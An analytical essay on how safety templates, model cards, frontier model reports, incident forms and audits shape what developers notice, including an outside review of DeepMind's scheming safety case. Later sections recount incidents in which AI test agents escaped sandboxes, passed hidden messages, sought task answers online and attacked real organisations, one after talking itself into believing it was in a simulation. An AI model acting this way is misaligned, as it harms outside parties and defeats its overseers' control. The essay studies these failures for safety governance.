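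The missing definition also affects the reviewers' best counter-example. DeepMind starts from the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and infers that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. This harm required no stealth and was severe by the reviewers' threshold, so the premise is false as DeepMind worded it. However, the outage might not count as severe under the description in DeepMind's other paper. The reviewers' other main example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls short of their threshold.

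The reviewers understood from DeepMind that it had worded the top claim broadly on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The claim was apparently not limited to deliberate sabotage, even though most of DeepMind's paper is about harm through scheming. The CrowdStrike outage began with a component fault, a bad update that the company's ordinary controls failed to stop. DeepMind had discussed harm from mistakes elsewhere, but the argument in this safety case dealt only with scheming. Here the format may have drawn attention away from ordinary faults and towards a goal-directed failure, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about templates.

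Emergent failures also received less attention. The reviewers could not find a description of the system the safety case covered. "AI model" might have meant the model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers drew their own diagram of a plausible system with 11 components, including the people who set tasks and approve results. In their view, DeepMind's tests examined only one component, the model itself. Such tests could not reveal a failure that occurs when a harmless model output combines with an overly broad permission and a tired person approving results.

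Two reviewers then weighed the test results by asking whether they would be more likely if each claim were true than if it were false. They used words instead of numbers:

| Ability | Claim that the model does poorly on DeepMind's tests | Claim that the model lacks the ability in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Moderate support | Weak support |
| Situational awareness | Moderate support | Weak support |

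The difference between the columns is reasonable. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness measured essentially the same ability, so they provide much less evidence than 11 separate tests would. A model could also fail them because it was bad at using tools, gave up too easily, or deliberately did badly. DeepMind had acknowledged this last possibility but not ruled it out. Still, these ratings are the judgement of two people who were looking for weaknesses. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but said that its outputs were not directly useful.

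The reviewers' list of defeaters offers a rough check on Leveson's argument about confirmation bias. The reviewers mark ten of its 20 entries as doubts that DeepMind had already raised, including that AI systems may act too fast for human oversight and that companies may oversee AI less closely than they oversee employees. Confirmation bias had not stopped DeepMind from noticing these problems. But the company kept its conclusion, and the reviewers say it neither estimated the risk these doubts left nor explained why that risk was acceptable. If bias was at work, it seems to have affected how DeepMind handled its doubts more than whether it had them.

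About half of the ten doubts that only the outsiders raised concern what the model could do in combination with its surroundings, for example when other software gives it information that it could not have worked out alone. DeepMind's own doubts touch on this mainly by noting that test results could change as the software around the model improves. The numbers are small and the sorting is approximate, but outside reviewers seem to have added most where the case had no description of the whole system.

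### Doubts that the structured review left behind

Before the structured work began, each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. At the end of the project the team returned to these notes and looked for points that the six-week structured review had not developed. It found four significant ones:

- The case was about whether the model was capable of scheming, not about its propensity, meaning how inclined it was to scheme.
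- It treated the capability as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part.
- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind called its argument an inability argument, but the discussion of human oversight made it look more like a control argument.

Some of these points reappear in the published review, which describes situational awareness as a matter of degree and includes a counter-case about weak oversight. Propensity is the clearest omission and the point that matters most for goal-directed failures. The reviewers noticed on first reading that the safety case left it out, and it was the most obvious gap, but their method did not lead them to develop the point, even though it was designed to expose such gaps.

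The reviewers say they might have developed these points with more time. The way they organised the work may also help explain why they didn't. They checked the argument claim by claim and labelled each defeater with the claim it challenged. DeepMind's top claim assumed misalignment, so no branch of the tree concerned the model's goals, and there was no obvious claim to attach a doubt about propensity to. The reviewers could have attached it to the top claim, as they did with their complaint about its wording, or written a counter-case about it. Their three counter-cases instead challenged DeepMind's reliance on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model without evidence about how the company manages it.

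This is a single episode, and the first reading was not a pure test of working without a template, because the team had studied safety-case methods the week before. Many of the problems in the structured review had also appeared in the team's combined first notes. The structured review added detail that a quick reading could not, such as whether the research DeepMind cited supported its claims. The better conclusion is that the structured review deepened most of the team's early doubts and let a few drop. The team could tell which ones only because it had kept its first notes.

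Reviewers who knew more about AI, testing and safety assurance also found it easier to identify problems on first reading, much as experience had helped the mechanics with the fault trees.

### Starting earlier or asking a different question

Feakins and colleagues argue that developers start AI safety cases too late. In their account, a developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and offers that as the reason to release it. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Tests without a crash are only one part of the argument that an aircraft is safe. A traditional safety case starts with hazards early in the design and continues until the system goes out of service. For an AI model, this would mean considering hazards when choosing the training data, or before adopting a design that makes the model's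 reasoning harder to follow.

Ibrahim Habli is an author of both this paper and the one that dismissed the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end. The positions are compatible. Safety cases do not have to come last, but many AI researchers have written about them as if they did, so the criticism may be fair when applied to AI even though it was unfair to older industries.

DeepMind's safety case gives this complaint some support. Barrett and colleagues found three descriptions of how a model might sabotage the company's work, but no log of hazards with their causes, consequences and severity, and no argument that the three covered everything important. DeepMind may have these documents but not have published them. The reviewers also found evidence attached directly to claims, with no argument for why it supported them. Feakins and colleagues found the same fault in the cyberattack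 template.

Starting the safety case earlier would give developers more chances to change a design, but the top claim would still steer their search for evidence. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They list only two hazardous events under it, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The sketch is only an illustration, but someone who filled it in could neglect a third hazard as easily as DeepMind's readers could.

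The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects safety cases to have bad "epistemic effects", because writing one puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. Greenblatt would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues see this as similar to their own criticism, and both do want evidence about risk to come before the argument. But Feakins and colleagues would keep the safety case and base it on earlier work, while Greenblatt objects to the task itself. If Greenblatt is right, starting the case on the first day of training would only give a developer more time to become attached to its conclusion.

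Buhl and colleagues argue instead that writing out a safety argument makes it easier to challenge and lets people see what follows when a piece of evidence changes, for example when a safeguard stops working. Because a safety case does not prescribe particular tests, developers can choose whatever methods suit a new system. Writing one can also raise questions that testing alone would not. A developer who has to justify "the model will not do this" must consider behaviour too rare to appear in thousands of tests but common enough to appear in billions of uses.

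The DeepMind review offers evidence for both sides. The reviewers could attack the assumption about human oversight because DeepMind had written it down as a claim, which supports Buhl and colleagues. If the company had published only its test results, the assumption might have remained unstated, leaving no claim for CrowdStrike to contradict. But DeepMind also listed ten serious doubts and still concluded that the model could not cause severe harm, which is roughly what Greenblatt would predict. One safety case cannot settle the question, particularly as the reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or meant it as research.

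Much of the value that Buhl and colleagues see in safety cases depends on good reviewers, and they acknowledge that inadequate cases might sometimes pass because review is subjective. Time also limits what review can achieve. DeepMind expected its case to hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for about four months. The outside review took three months and appeared nearly a year after the case did. Even if the reviewers had started on the day the case was published, their findings would have had only about a month to affect those models.

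## Model cards and frontier model reports: which boxes exist and which are filled

A safety document can omit a subject because the template has no heading for it or because the author left the heading blank. A missing heading can be fixed by changing the template, but a blank one requires someone to do the work and perhaps someone else to check it. In the outside review of DeepMind's safety case, a doubt about the model's inclinations got lost partly because the argument had no branch for it. Finding out how often authors leave headings blank takes more than one document. Model cards can show this because thousands of developers have written them under much the same headings.

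### What the original headings can hold

The table below shows invented entries from a model card that the company selling the warehouse its forecasting program might publish. The card uses the nine headings that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, and the middle column gives the kind of failure each heading suits best.

| Heading | Kind of failure | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | None | Version 3, released in March |
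| Intended use | Emergent | Not for shops that count their own restocking orders as demand |
| Factors | Component | Fresh or tinned goods, summer or winter |
| Metrics | Goal-directed | Average error, on the assumption that shortages and surpluses cost the same |
| Evaluation data | Emergent | Past sales, from before any agent acted on the forecasts |
| Training data | Component | Two years of orders, with three weeks missing |
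| Quantitative analyses | Component | Error of 8% for tinned goods and 25% for fresh |
| Ethical considerations | Any | Shortages would hit customers who cannot shop elsewhere |
| Caveats and recommendations | Any | Forecasts may run away if they drive the orders |

An author who knew about an emergent or goal-directed failure would therefore have a place to report it. The last two headings could hold almost anything, but they are also the vaguest, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that vague headings bring few examples to mind. The most specific instructions in the original proposal are about measurement. Under them, developers should report results for each factor and for combinations of factors, such as results for older women. But these are combinations of characteristics within one model's results, while the warehouse's trouble came from a combination of programs.

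A model card also describes only one model, and another company may have built the buying agent. Neither company's card is the obvious place for a warning about the pair, and each company may be unaware that the other's product is in use.

The form that accompanies the European Union's code of practice has no category for known failures. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the form's categories as licensing, identification, technical specifications, intended uses, integration, training method, datasets, and energy and computing. The form does include a line for reducing bias in the data. A separate chapter of the code covers the gravest risks, but it applies only to the most advanced models. A company with a less advanced model could therefore complete every field without describing anything that might go wrong.

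### What developers wrote

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) counted the model card sections that developers had filled in on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Of 74,970 model repositories, 32,111 had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
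| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The template included a heading for limitations, but more than four in five authors omitted the section or left it empty. Popular models had one more often, though most of the top 100 still did not.

The training section of a model card is easier to write than the limitations section because it records what the developer has already done. About 40% of completed training sections listed settings such as batch size, which a developer can copy from the training program. To write about limitations, the developer has to test for failures or imagine them. Hugging Face's user research found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write.

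A completed section may also contain little information. Only 17.4% of cards had a limitations section, and only 27.2% of those sections discussed limits of the model itself, such as the longest text it can accept. Fewer than 5% of all cards therefore had a limitations section that covered this. Among the top 100 models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for example that the model was not intended for production. A disclaimer may protect the developer, but users learn very little from it about how the model fails. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set, the practice Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to change.

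Software can fill in some sections of a model card. Of the 639 cards with an environmental impact section, 542 apparently got it from software that builds models and writes part of the card automatically. This works for carbon emissions because a program can estimate them from the computing it has used. A program of that kind can't determine whether a forecasting model's output will someday go to an automated buying agent.

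Liang and colleagues detected sections by searching for keywords, so they may have missed limitations that an author discussed under another heading. They also found the gap widening, as the share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.2% a week while the shares for most other sections fell.

Documentation for datasets was similarly lopsided. In 2024 Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou published an analysis of 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. In the cards for the most downloaded datasets, about 70% of the text described the data and its structure. The section on considerations for using the data, where an author would discuss bias and social impact, took up about 2%.

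*Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures, from Hugging Face in June 2024. Among 456,545 ready-to-use models, developers had documented an evaluation for 15.9% and risks for 2.2%. The 2.2% is not directly comparable with the earlier 17.4% for limitations, because Liang and colleagues counted only models that had cards. Their figure is about 7% as a share of all repositories, and the two teams also used different definitions.

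Chakraborti and colleagues then examined 7,902 open-source models with enough information to compare. Developers who reported an evaluation were also much more likely to document risks, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as a model's age and popularity. But among 789 models entered in a public contest for language models, higher-scoring models were less likely to come with a description of their risks. The template was the same for everyone, so the difference probably lies in what the developers wanted, since a contest that ranks models by accuracy gives entrants no reason to document limitations.

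These counts show that developers record what they did much more often than what could go wrong. An FMEA worksheet has other faults, but it makes it hard to leave out what could go wrong. The counts don't show that the headings favour component faults, because an empty limitations section omits known bugs as well as misplaced goals.

### Whether prompts change what people notice

Fill rates show only what authors wrote, and an author may notice a problem without writing it down. In 2021, Karen Boyd tested noticing more directly by giving 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asking them to think aloud as they worked with it. Eleven also received a datasheet, a document in a set format that describes how a dataset was collected and what it is suitable for. These engineers mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the 12 without a datasheet.

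This is one of the few comparisons with a group that had no template, and the template helped. However, the engineers read a datasheet that someone else had completed, so they had extra facts as well as headings. A plain memo with the same facts might have worked equally well. The study also concerned ethical problems in data, so it can't show whether the engineers would have become more or less alert to a failure elsewhere in the system.

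In 2023, Avinash Bhat and colleagues found a substantial gap between the model-card proposal and the cards that people published. They built a tool called DocML that prompts data scientists to fill in a card, especially its sections on ethics, while they are still developing the model. Prompting early makes sense because a developer who has just thrown out bad data will remember why. After a laboratory study, the researchers reported that DocML improved the quality of documentation, though better documentation does not necessarily mean that developers find more hazards.

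One member of Liang and colleagues' team, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. Downloads measure popularity, and a card can attract more users to a flawed model without making anyone safer. The time per card is more useful to know, because it suggests that most of the empty boxes could be filled with something quickly, at least by a person who knew the field and was paid to do it.

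### The European list of four risks

The most advanced models now come with frontier model reports, long safety documents that a developer publishes or files with a regulator. The European Union's Code of Practice requires one from each company that signs its safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The people who led the code's drafting expected the safety chapter to cover only about five to 15 companies.

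The text of the Code, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or worse.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated cyberattacks that a model makes possible.
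- Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take important decisions.

Loss of control covers goal-directed failures, and the Code lists misalignment with human intent, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals among its possible origins. To complete its report, a signatory must therefore address the possibility that its model pursues the wrong objective. The claim that required formats omit such failures is out of date for this small group of companies.

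The content under the heading could still be narrow. For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, but including its propensities is optional. DeepMind's safety case likewise relied on capability alone. The Code does require a general description of the model's propensities elsewhere in the report, but a company could decide that the risk is acceptable using capability tests alone.

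### Risks that are not on the list

The Code lists four risks and then an open category, much like the car diagram with its branch for "all other problems". The Code's drafters gave much more guidance on filling the open category than the psychologists did. Signatories must list further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking past incidents and near misses into account. They then examine the nature and possible sources of each risk, decide which ones count as systemic, and describe this process in the report.

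The Code lists 37 possible sources, including tendencies to collude, conflict, or fail to coordinate with other AI systems. It also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. An article in Tech Policy Press welcomes the Code as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interaction between agents.

Acknowledging a source of risk is a weaker duty than assessing a named risk. A company has to assess loss of control even if it thinks the danger is trivial, but it has to assess a risk from colluding agents only if its own process has identified that risk or if collusion could contribute to one of the four named risks. A summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes four risks that providers must always assess from others that they are expected to identify.

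The test for what counts as a systemic risk may also exclude some emergent failures. One essential characteristic is that the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The warehouse's runaway orders required only a simple forecast and a simple rule. If thousands of shops adopted the same two programs, the shortages could be serious, but a company could reasonably argue that the danger was unrelated to advanced capabilities and leave it off the list.

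*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a collection of safe agents "does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". It describes six ways in which groups of agents fail, including errors that cascade from one agent to the next. These six failures give an analyst much more specific things to check for than the phrase "interactions with other AI models". But the paper covers only agents controlled by a single organisation. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* notes that when agents belong to different organisations, no organisation's controls reach all of them. Similarly, each company's report covers its own models, so no single report covers all the agents in such a system.

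The Code says that companies' assessments should cover other software the model is likely to work with, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, as well as the model itself. The report must also state the conditions under which the company's argument for accepting the risk would no longer hold, which is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby want from defeaters. For example, a company that wrote "this argument fails if agents can communicate outside the channels we monitor" would give its staff something to watch for.

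### Duties in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

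The second of these covers a case that falls between two European headings. The Code describes cyber offence mostly as helping malicious people, and loss of control as people no longer being able to direct or stop a model. Neither description fits very well when an agent attacks a computer system without being told to, and its developer could switch it off at any time. California's wording fits this case closely if the possible damage is large enough. Developers must also address the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

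New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties broadly follow California's, but developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

### When the box is full

Readers can't detect a bad argument in a completed section by checking which headings a report has or how many are filled in. METR, the testing organisation, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with access to material left out of the public versions.

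The first was a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic had devoted an entire report to a goal-directed failure before any regulator could require one. The next report in the series covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

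A section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argues that there is very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that the report does not adequately support this conclusion. The section existed and was filled in, so a regulator with a checklist could have ticked the box. METR's criticism is of the argument, and the risk itself might still be low.

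The review seems to have had some effect. METR updated it to anticipate changes to the report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text accordingly. That is a good reason to pair a template with a knowledgeable outside reader. But Anthropic's August 2026 report had no such reader at first. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the authority to request an external review and had not used it.

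Company frameworks set out how each developer will look for risks. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in older industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and almost none of the frameworks had a systematic way of looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. The scores depend on how the researchers weighted their criteria, and a company may do more than it writes down. Still, the finding suggests that developers put most of their effort into the risks they can already name.

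### The agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI, in its technical report on the incident, describes a combination of causes, and all three kinds of failure are among them:

| What contributed | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| A service that supplied the agents with software had security flaws that nobody knew about | Component |
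| Agents in separate tests used that service to leave one another messages and share what they had found | Emergent |
| Agents hunted for the answers to their tasks online, after training had rewarded similar shortcuts | Goal-directed |

The messages began in May. At that stage the agents did not need a security flaw, because they were using a shared login that OpenAI had given them to download software. The login worked, the service stored what they wrote, and each agent was trying to finish its task. Checking these parts separately would probably not have revealed the message board. OpenAI similarly warns that agents can combine security weaknesses into routes that may not be apparent when people assess each weakness separately.

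Some of the tests also seem to have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were therefore more than 40 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one. An FMEA of the test could have included a row for "task has no solution", with a misleading score as the obvious effect. It would have been much harder to foresee that an agent would break into another company.

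### What earlier reports had recorded

OpenAI had reported a similar but smaller incident almost two years earlier. The system card for its o1 model, from September 2024, describes a hacking test in which the target failed to start because of a fault in the test equipment. The model looked around, found that another mistake had left the test system's controls open, and used them to get the answer. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but said it showed elements of power seeking, because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible.

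The report had a place for the problem, and its authors noticed the problem and understood why it mattered. This is hard to reconcile with the view that templates are to blame for what engineers miss. The report listed the problem under cybersecurity as a surprising example, and it is unclear who would have been responsible for asking what a more capable model would do in the same situation.

OpenAI's staff had more recent warnings too. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the hacking tests, but the staff on call advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand how significant the messages were. The company had the necessary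 observations but failed at that point to pass them on and weigh them properly, and a new heading in a public report might not have changed that.

The larger gap is in when a report is due. The European Code requires a company to file its model report before placing a model on the market. Signatories must also assess risks during development, but a model that never reaches the market never triggers the full report. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion, so there might have been no report on it, however well the headings were designed.

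METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from misaligned agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The subject is right, but the assessment covered only the four weeks to 16 March, and the agents at OpenAI began leaving messages in May. Similarly, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, six days before OpenAI told the public what its agents had done.

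### Mistaking the world for a test

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations over six runs. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

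The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. In fact the machines were online, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests. When the models found real computers, they mostly took them for part of the exercise. They differed in what they did once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on.
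- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the package.
- A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Developers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave well only because it thinks someone is watching. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes remarked that it was being tested. The European Code's definition of deception includes a related example, a model that detects a test and deliberately does badly. A section headed "Does the model recognise tests?" would therefore treat suspicion as the danger, whereas Mythos 5 was too ready to believe it was in a test. A better section would report how often the model mistakes a test for reality and how often it makes the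 reverse error. The reverse error is harder to measure, because anything the developer sets up to measure it is itself a test.

OpenAI and Anthropic classify their incidents differently. OpenAI describes its own as misaligned behaviour in an unusual situation. Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The distinction is partly fair, because OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, while Anthropic's used an open network connection after being told that nothing they could reach through it was real. But "operational failure" fits the open connection better than the conduct of Opus 4.7, which identified its target as a real company and kept attacking. The classification matters because it suggests who should fix the problem. Engineers can close a network connection without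 changing how the model behaves the next time somebody leaves one open. Anthropic does plan more training on the behaviour of Mythos 5, so the label has not prevented work on the model here.

The incidents also show that a well-filled section might reveal little. The European Code requires companies to include at least five random samples from each relevant test. If Anthropic's 141,006 runs had all belonged to one test, five samples would have had about a one in 4,700 chance of including any of the six runs. The Code also requires companies to supply any runs that bear on their understanding of a risk, but a company can supply only the runs it has found. Anthropic found the six runs because it looked for a specific kind of failure that another company had just described.

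More cases followed within days. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 5 August that one agent had faked identities to plant malware and another had broken into a real website. One set of disclosures came from the British government's AI safety institute, whose evaluation found that agents running on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions online, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

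### Which incident forms would have covered them

Incident reports are templates too, and their definitions determine which events are reported to a regulator. The European Code counts a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text explicitly includes cyberattacks. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits this definition fairly easily. A signatory has five days to report such a breach after learning that its model was involved.

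California's definition is narrower. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It does not clearly cover a break-in that injured nobody.

A bill in the US Congress would leave a wider gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. But as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, developers would have to report incidents only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The intrusion happened during a structured test, so it might not have been reportable under the bill. The draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything. The drafters apparently assumed that the effects of a test would stay contained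 within it, as had been reasonable for most of the history of software testing.

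## How audits turn filling in the template into the job

Someone usually checks a completed template. Regulators, customers and head offices send auditors to check whether an organisation conforms to a standard. Auditors rarely have time to watch much of the work, so they rely heavily on documents, and the staff know that. A template can therefore narrow attention even if it doesn't affect an engineer's memory, because people look after whatever an auditor will ask to see.

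### From a safety rule to a weekly log

Suppose the warehouse starts supplying hospitals, and a health regulator orders it to make sure that its buying agent never leaves a hospital without essential goods. The regulator's inspector visits only one day a year, so the inspector asks for evidence of what happened on the other days. The managers offer a weekly log in which a supervisor compares 20 "discontinued" labels with the suppliers' catalogues, and the inspector accepts it. From then on, a complete log counts as control of the agent, and a missing week counts as a violation even if the shelves were full.

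The supervisor used to spend five hours a week walking the aisles and following up anything odd. Filling in the log takes three of those hours, and four once an auditor wants photographs. That leaves one hour for everything else, including "awaiting new packaging", the label the agent has begun to use instead. Nobody decided to stop checking that label, but the supervisor's responsibility has narrowed from stock problems in general to the log.

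Each of these people acted sensibly, and regulators of real workplaces face the inspector's difficulty all the time. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian safety inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) give the example of crews who maintain roadside water systems. Even the crew's own company has to phone the supervisor to find them, so the crew always knows that a visitor is coming. Regulators therefore turn to things they can inspect, such as risk assessments, method statements and safety cases. Provan and Rae call these activities "safety work", as distinct from the "safety of work", which depends on the surroundings, the tools, the people nearby and how someone does the task.

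Rae told the inspectors that very little specific evidence connects safety work with how safe the work is, though he accepted that safety work sometimes makes a big difference. Organisations also do safety work for other reasons, such as showing outsiders that they are safe and keeping a management system running. Provan came across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop.

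Field workers at another company told Provan that they reported only the incidents they could not hide, such as broken equipment that the engineers would discover anyway. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that records can fill up with component faults for reasons unrelated to a form's headings. A near miss caused by two crews following incompatible instructions is easier to hide than a broken pump because it leaves nothing for an engineer to find.

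### Four theories of the gap

Sociologists have several explanations for organisations like the warehouse, and they disagree about what the log does to the work.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many formal procedures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they are efficient. This matters most where outsiders find it hard to judge results, as with schools. The procedures often conflict with the practical work, and enforcing them strictly would expose the conflict. Organisations therefore keep the procedures on paper and let staff do the work informally, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. In safety, decoupling means a gap between an organisation's formal safety documents and what it does.

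Decoupled organisations try to keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a ceremony. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and government departments cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because close inspection would undermine the assumption that everyone is competent and acting in good faith. In this version of the warehouse story, the supervisor ticks the log in ten minutes and walks the aisles as before. The template would then have little effect, good or bad, on what anyone notices.

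Michael Power expects the opposite. In *The Audit Society* (first published in 1997), Power (1999) argues that audits impose their own values and often harm the organisations that undergo them. Critics complained that the book lacked a mechanism. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) proposes the audit trail, the chain of records from which an auditor can reconstruct what happened. People who maintain the trail may know that it gives a reduced picture of their work, but by producing it repeatedly they come to treat it as the facts, and they extend it to new areas without being told to. On this account, a supervisor would stop walking the aisles and, after a year, think of a good week as one with a complete log.

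In Lauren Edelman's theory, regulated organisations help set the standard for their own compliance. American laws against discrimination at work left employers to decide much of what compliance involved. Employers responded with grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, which came to symbolise compliance, first inside companies and later in court. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues studied 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the mere presence of these structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated (*When organizations rule*, 2011). Judges were most likely to do so when they had to rule on something they could not observe directly.

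The warehouse's managers designed the log. If other warehouses copy it, an inspector may come to think that "control" means a log of 20 labels, although no regulator chose that number or that label. Something similar may be happening with frontier AI, where Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks of their own design before California required the largest developers to publish one.

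Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that the usual idea of decoupling leaves out a more common problem. Pressure for accountability has made organisations bring their practices into line with their policies, but the policies may not achieve their purpose. This gap between means and ends, as they call it, arises where people cannot easily see whether an activity works. It leads organisations to add complexity, reform themselves continually and divert resources from their main goals. Here, the supervisor conscientiously checks 20 labels every week while the agent uses a different label. Bromley and Powell base their claim that this problem is now more common on a review of existing research, not on a count of cases.

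### What a complete log can hide

These theories describe different behaviour behind the same paperwork. For the claim that templates narrow attention, it matters a great deal which behaviour an investigator finds:

| | What the supervisor does | What the inspector sees | Why nobody catches the agent's new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliance | Keeps no log | No log | Nobody checks any labels |
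| Empty compliance | Ticks all 52 weeks the night before the visit | A complete log | Nobody checks any labels |
| Sincere compliance with a narrow form | Checks 20 "discontinued" labels every week | A complete log | The supervisor checks only the label that the log covers |

Sincere compliance is the only kind that directly supports the claim that templates shape attention, because the form has directed a willing person towards one hazard and away from another. Even then, an investigator would need to know whether the supervisor would have noticed the new label without a log to fill in.

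Empty compliance supports the claim that templates create unwarranted confidence, because it reassures the inspector. That is different from the claim that templates shape what engineers notice. Non-compliance supports neither claim, and better headings would not fix it. Researchers who study safety paperwork often mix these cases, partly because a complete log looks the same whether the supervisor was lazy or careful.

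### What safety researchers have found in the paperwork

A safety document can also allow work to begin. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) calls a document an "enabling device" when it gets work past an obstacle such as a clause in a contract. A builder who may not start digging without a risk assessment has a strong reason to produce one, and the digging can start once it exists, whether or not the trench is any safer.

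Hutchinson and colleagues describe what can happen when such a document becomes mostly symbolic. Its assumptions seem more real because someone has written them down. People can feel they have solved a problem when they haven't, and they begin to manage the document instead of the hazard. The warehouse log fits this description fairly well, but the paper is theoretical and does not establish how often any of this happens.

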